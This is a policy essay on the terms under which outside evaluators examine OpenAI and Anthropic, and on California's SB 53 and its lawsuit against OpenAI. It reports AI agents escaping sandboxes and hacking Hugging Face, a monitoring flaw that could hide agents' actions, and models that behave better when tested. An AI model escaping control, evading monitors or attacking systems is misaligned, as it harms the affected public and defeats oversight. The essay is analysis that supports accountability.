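For now, embedded evaluators are more likely to affect the company they work inside. If they can see what it does and tell the public, they raise the chance that it gets caught when it breaks a promise (q in the worked example).

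Outsiders have usually seen much less. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, and found that developers had run 68% of them internally. Outside evaluators often have limited access to models, little information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Even METR worked informally for years, and said in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments with the companies whose models it tested.

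### What an observer needs

A developer may promise to monitor everything its AI agents do on its own computers but miss some of their actions. An outsider who tests the finished model won't find this gap, because it is in the company's systems. Finding it requires access to the code and records, and often to an employee who can point out that the records are incomplete. METR and Redwood Research had that kind of access at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

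The evaluator also has to be free to publish. If only the company's managers read the report, they can fix any shortfall it describes, but the public can't tell whether the company kept its promise.

Independence matters because an evaluator that depends on the company for income, or wants to be invited back, has a reason to be lenient. Independence also affects the executives, who tend to examine their own case more carefully when they can't predict the evaluator's verdict.

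Finally, a board, a regulator or the company itself must be required to act on the findings. Otherwise the company can accept the embarrassment and continue as before.

Anthropic has published a similar list. It wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Expertise matters because some models behave better when they can tell they are being tested, and an evaluator has to be able to notice this. But the list doesn't require anyone to act on what the evaluators find.

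*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes outside evaluators who produce new facts, for example by trying to break into a system, from those who judge evidence the company has gathered. The two kinds of work require quite different skills, and an evaluator who only judges evidence depends on the company to gather the right evidence and hand it over.

### From an essay to a contract

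Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, in the first of his two essays on pacing AI development. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

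Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this, with "employee-like access" to its systems. A few days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Here a rival's promise led OpenAI to promise more, although competition usually gives companies a reason to promise less. However, Altman made his pledge in a post on X, and it is unclear from the phrase "employee-like access" which employee's access he meant.

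Evaluators tried to settle such details themselves in a public letter that month. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI.

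In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and doesn't explain how evaluators should work. A company could therefore satisfy it while giving evaluators much less than employee-like access.

Meanwhile, the companies were negotiating privately with evaluators. As recently as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An existing contract that Reuters saw lets a company block publication of confidential information.

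Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Companies and evaluators could still easily disagree about what to publish, because a detail of how a model was trained can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

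By 8 October, Anthropic had become more open in its talks with some evaluators. On 14 October, METR published a proposal that included private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That was just under five weeks after Amodei's essay. OpenAI took just over nine weeks to sign with its evaluators.

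### What the companies signed

OpenAI reached agreements on 16 November with METR and three other research organizations. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire analyzes models' internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcements at length. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives more details of Anthropic's terms.

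| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Unclear |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | METR: misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: weaknesses in alignment tests. Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training |
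| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | METR: anything outside the agreed access. Transluce: models and documents that OpenAI hasn't approved |
| Staff interviews | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before a substantive talk with anyone else | Transluce: approved researchers. Otherwise unclear |
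| Redaction rights | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavorable | OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information |
| Right to disclose limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its report | OpenAI's standard practice lets evaluators disclose major redactions |
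| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Unclear |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these on paper, but no other evaluator there has them. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR's tier, the top one, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's remaining firm commitments mostly concern the danger from these weapons, but SecureBio needs the company's permission to publish its view of that danger. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

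Apollo's agreement is more restrictive, especially about what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also means the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, even when the tip was accurate.

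Apollo will assess four claims: that OpenAI's training didn't reward its models for working against the company, that thorough testing doesn't bring out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected unreleased models, training data, flagged behavior and records of changes to training. This is far more than an outsider could get by testing ChatGPT. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list questions it couldn't answer.

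However, as OpenAI describes them, none of the four projects at the company mainly examines whether it follows its own safety framework. If OpenAI's leaders overruled the Safety Advisory Group on a launch, an evaluator studying deceptive models would not necessarily find out. METR's remit at Anthropic covers the company's practices, so METR is better suited to catching a broken promise.

### Whether OpenAI did what Altman said

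Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said an employee could hardly work under such rules.

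Conversations with staff matter because, as Von Arx put it, employees tell evaluators what they are missing. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees who aren't on the approved list have reason to keep quiet, though those on it know they are allowed to talk.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the evaluators' teams. In a footnote, OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. (The publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

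OpenAI replied to NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish good practice. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

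The industry has no agreed standard, but there was plenty of existing work to draw on. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, had described its members' practices for outside assessments. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had recommended ways to design them. METR's proposal and Anthropic's agreement were both a month old. Altman's pledge also came with its own standard, because OpenAI knows what access its employees have.

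A better defense is that OpenAI is being cautious. A company that gives outsiders its source code can't take the knowledge back, so it is reasonable to begin with a pilot. Mowshowitz thinks the chosen evaluators are good and is glad that OpenAI started the program voluntarily, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because Altman promised employee-like access and OpenAI has so far provided much narrower access. OpenAI could still keep the pledge, since Altman set no deadline and the company can expand the program.

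ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the program as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but he notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. Because the company could point to a later, vaguer promise that it was keeping, it didn't need to withdraw or rewrite the earlier one.

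### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Both companies select their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up for their privileged access. An evaluator who publishes something damaging may not be invited back.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also relies on for research and engineering. It is therefore financially independent of any one company, but a company that denied it access could still make its work much harder.

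Accenture has closer ties to the company it will examine. In September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. This looks like the kind of relationship that the evaluators' letter opposed. An honest consultant could still do good work, but readers would find a favorable report harder to trust.

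OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its assessments will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much evidence of whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

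Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a regulator chooses a bank's examiners, and the bank can't send them away.

### What evaluators have managed to publish

None of OpenAI's four evaluators appears to have published findings from the new program by the end of November 2026. Apollo's four months would end around mid-March 2027 if it began at once. But METR had already published other work from inside both companies, under several different terms.

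METR has shown that an evaluator can criticize a company and still be invited back. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially at an earlier stage. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later.

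For the review after the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. If they had left after two days, they would have based their conclusions on poorer data.

The three researchers also had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers stood by their findings, but a review like this can't offer much assurance that nothing else went wrong.

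OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but acknowledged that concern about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on future access can affect a report, even when the evaluator takes no money.

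METR and Redwood had even less freedom in their pilot review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August and found the monitoring flaw. Each group sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The two groups couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's agreement is less restrictive on this point, so OpenAI's terms improved over the autumn.

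The deepest investigation so far is METR's report of 5 November on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR began the work on 12 August under an earlier arrangement, separate from the one for embedded evaluators, and finished on 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff members, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

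METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.7 times in a recent system card. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which nobody outside the company could have tested.

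METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

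That second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster progress would make the race worse. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the recipe secret, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction each reason required. A regulator or another independent group could read the full report confidentially and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions.

The findings are also relevant to Anthropic's research threshold, which a model can cross by doubling the overall rate of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the report as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

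METR's central estimates put Anthropic slightly below the threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. But the uncertainty is far larger than the shortfall, and progress on well-defined tasks may not match overall progress. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. So METR could show the public that Anthropic was close to the threshold, but Anthropic would still decide whether it had crossed it.

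### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, is the broadest attempt to find out what happens after an evaluation. Its researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about advanced models. Of these, 211 described a problem with an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

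The researchers judged 179 of the findings to involve a significant risk, then looked for each company's response. They counted only specific measures in proportion to the problem, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and credit the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

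The companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the problems. Suppose an evaluator finds a way to get bomb-making instructions from a model and the company blocks it the next day. If the company says nothing, or announces the fix without mentioning the evaluator, the study counts no response. A company might keep quiet because the details would help attackers, because it disagrees with the finding, or because it has already withdrawn the model.

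The study also leaves out reports that evaluators gave to companies in confidence. These might have more influence than public ones, because a company can fix a problem before the public hears about it.

Some errors also overstate evaluators' influence. A company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work, and the study would still count it as a response. METR and Redwood, for example, hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they found. A company might also have already planned a fix that the study credited to evaluators. The 25 documented responses therefore don't show that evaluators changed 25 decisions.

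The study measures how often the public can trace a finding to a fix. That is still useful, because a company that wants people to trust its safety promises has a reason to publicize its fixes when it is safe to do so. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also worked on the paper by Charnock and colleagues about expanding evaluators' access, so he is not neutral. But the study's definition of a response is clear enough for a critic to check the count.

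Governments did little more than the companies, at least in public. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case. All the reports predate the embedded evaluators' contracts, so the study can't show whether closer access raises these numbers. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, modeled on those used in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance.

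*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects to the whole approach, arguing that evaluators let companies carry on until an outsider proves a system is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove it is safe. This is a fair criticism of the findings in the Belfer study, most of which required no public action from the company. It applies less to Apollo's project, which tests OpenAI's claims about safety. But the published terms don't require OpenAI to stop if Apollo finds that one of those claims is false.

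The companies could add such a requirement to the contracts without waiting for a law. For example, a developer could promise to answer each serious finding publicly within 30 days, either by describing a fix that the evaluator has checked or by explaining why it disagrees. The developer could still give a bad answer, but the public would be able to see it. If the finding contradicted a safety claim that the developer had relied on to train or release a model, the developer would stop that work until the board had replied.

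## When a public promise can be enforced in law

An evaluator could sue a developer for breaking a contract, but a small nonprofit that wants to be invited back probably wouldn't. A state government has less to lose by suing. It can act under a statute that requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, or under consumer law, which treats a false assurance about safety as deception. California has both kinds of law, and in November 2026 it sued OpenAI under its consumer law.

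### What SB 53 makes binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets out the text of the law, which covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would not have those duties, even if its model were as capable as OpenAI's.

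A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

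Because a developer must "comply with" its framework, a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework. But the developer still decides what to promise. Its framework has to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, deployment decisions, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The law sets no thresholds and doesn't require a developer to promise a delay. A framework might satisfy the requirement on deployment decisions by saying only that executives will review the test results and safeguards before each launch.

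Other duties make it easier to detect when a developer has broken its promises. A developer that releases a new model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of what it did to follow its framework. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators could request it later. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

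The public learns much less about models that a developer uses only internally. The developer sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Legislators had removed internal risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so embedded evaluators may not be protected.

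An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own protocols. Under the enacted law, developers only have to explain how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were with each new model.

### The cost of breaking or rewriting a framework

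The state's Attorney General enforces SB 53's civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed.

In the earlier example, a developer that broke its promise had a 50% chance of losing $3 billion, an expected cost of $1.5 billion. Adding a $1 million penalty to that loss would raise the expected cost to $1.5005 billion, and a $10 million penalty would raise it to $1.505 billion. Both are well below the $2 billion that the developer would lose by waiting.

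The law can deter a company even when the penalty is small. Customers and investors may react more strongly to a ruling that a company broke the law than to a critic's claim that it broke a promise. Employees have a better argument against a launch if they can call it illegal, and many executives would probably rather miss a launch date than knowingly break the law.

SB 53 does much less to discourage rewriting. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't need to give notice beforehand or get anyone else's approval, so it could apparently drop a safeguard, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The law does prohibit keeping such a change secret, but Anthropic was already publishing an explanation of each change, so the rule gives a company like that almost no new reason to avoid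 a rewrite.

### The dispute over GPT‑5.3‑Codex

Vague wording can also make it hard to tell whether a developer has broken the law. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model. According to its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

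OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul deadline, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity ability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it believed GPT‑5.3‑Codex lacked that autonomy. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model.

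OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it published the clarification alongside a model that benefited from it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the rule was clarified or changed. The exemption also depends on OpenAI's own judgement of how autonomous the model is.

SB 53's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it doesn't cover the duty to comply, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. In contract disputes, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it. A California court might hesitate to do so before imposing a penalty, since OpenAI could reasonably object that its framework didn't clearly contain the rule it was accused of breaking.

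The dispute resurfaced after the Hugging Face break-in in July, when safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. The agents kept up the attack for two and a half days, which suggests they were fairly autonomous. They ran on experimental models, though, so the incident doesn't show whether OpenAI was right about GPT‑5.3‑Codex.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

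On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents in which its agents had acted without authorization. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure "sandboxes", isolated computer environments meant to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage.

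Bonta calls those assurances misleading. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

Some of OpenAI's admissions help the state's case. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI acknowledged it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. California says the company also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

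The state makes two claims. It sues under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought under SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter because a violation of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

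SB 53 is poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack. It treats a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California doesn't have to meet either condition to prove deception or a public nuisance.

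Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. He also wants the company to return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The penalties depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million customers who had read a misleading assurance, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a fine, because it might slow the company's research.

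OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the Attorney General.

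Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models, which supports Pusateri's point about the industry but doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring and sandboxes. Bonta also disputes that OpenAI has cooperated. He alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

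No court has ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK. Six days after suing, Bonta repeated in his newsletter his allegation that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Assurances and promises

Even a complete victory for California might not make a promise to pause enforceable. The assurances about monitoring and sandboxes described what OpenAI was supposedly already doing, so the state can compare them with what it was actually doing at the time. A promise to pause is about the future, and a company might break it because circumstances changed. To show that such a promise was deceptive when made, the state would probably need evidence that the company didn't intend to keep it or knew that it couldn't.

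A company that openly withdraws a promise faces even less legal risk under consumer law, because the public can read the new policy. Consumer law would therefore have been hard to use against Anthropic's policy rewrite in February 2026, unless the company had kept advertising the promise after deciding to drop it.

Other states have relied on deception law, mostly in cases about ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General, for example, accused OpenAI and Altman of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety "while falsely assuring users it was safe". Cases like this may make companies more careful about how they describe a product, but they don't test whether a company must keep an if-then commitment.

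### How liability can reward vaguer promises

If a developer launched a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, its legal position in California would depend partly on what it had said beforehand. The table gives a rough assessment because courts have not decided most of these questions.

| What the developer had said | Breach of its framework under SB 53 | Deception | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
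| "We will wait until safeguard Y is in place" | Fairly easy to prove | Possible, if it never meant to wait | Possible |
| "We will apply appropriate safeguards" | Hard to prove | Hard to prove | Possible |
| It promised to wait, then withdrew the promise and explained why | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend promising "appropriate" safeguards, even to a company that fully intended to wait.

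Companies that speak frankly about danger face a similar legal risk. On 12 November, four days before California sued, advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX to halt their further AI development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

The groups' filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), draws heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

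If warnings like these help plaintiffs win, companies will have a reason to stop giving them. That would be a serious loss for the public, because Anthropic's Risk Reports are useful only if the company is willing to admit in them that its models are dangerous.

So far there is little evidence that SB 53 has weakened companies' frameworks. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The law may have contributed, since it could have made breaking that promise illegal. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and it had begun loosening the promise almost a year before California enacted SB 53.

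SB 53 may also have improved the weakest frameworks, since xAI missed its own deadline but met the law's. The law could lead reluctant companies to promise more while also leading ambitious ones to promise less.

METR's count of frameworks with conditions for halting deployment or development would be a good baseline for checking this, because it dates from the month before SB 53 took effect. A drop since then, mainly among companies subject to the law, would be much better evidence than the timing of Anthropic's rewrite.

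### Rules for what a framework must contain

The nuisance claim against OpenAI could give developers less reason to keep their promises vague, because it depends on the danger the company created, and a developer that had promised nothing could still lose such a case. However, such lawsuits usually follow an accident, and developers can't work out in advance from the threat of one which safeguards would be enough.

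Legislators could address that by requiring every framework to name a measurable test result that triggers a delay and the safeguard that would end it. A developer could still choose a result that its models would never produce, so a regulator would need the power to reject that choice. Legislators could also require a developer to give a set period of notice before weakening its framework.

SB 53's provisions for updates don't address this problem. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but the department doesn't have to recommend what frameworks should contain.

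The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a minimum standard. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. In a letter about California's plans, OpenAI (2025) said that it intended to sign the code and that the code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that a comparable California rule was unworkable.

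Passing a stricter law could still be difficult. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier attempt to regulate the most powerful models, and a working group he convened later helped shape SB 53. The leading companies' promises made SB 53 easier to write, since legislators could require developers to do what those companies said they were already doing. If those companies now promise less, legislators will have fewer existing commitments to draw on for the next law.
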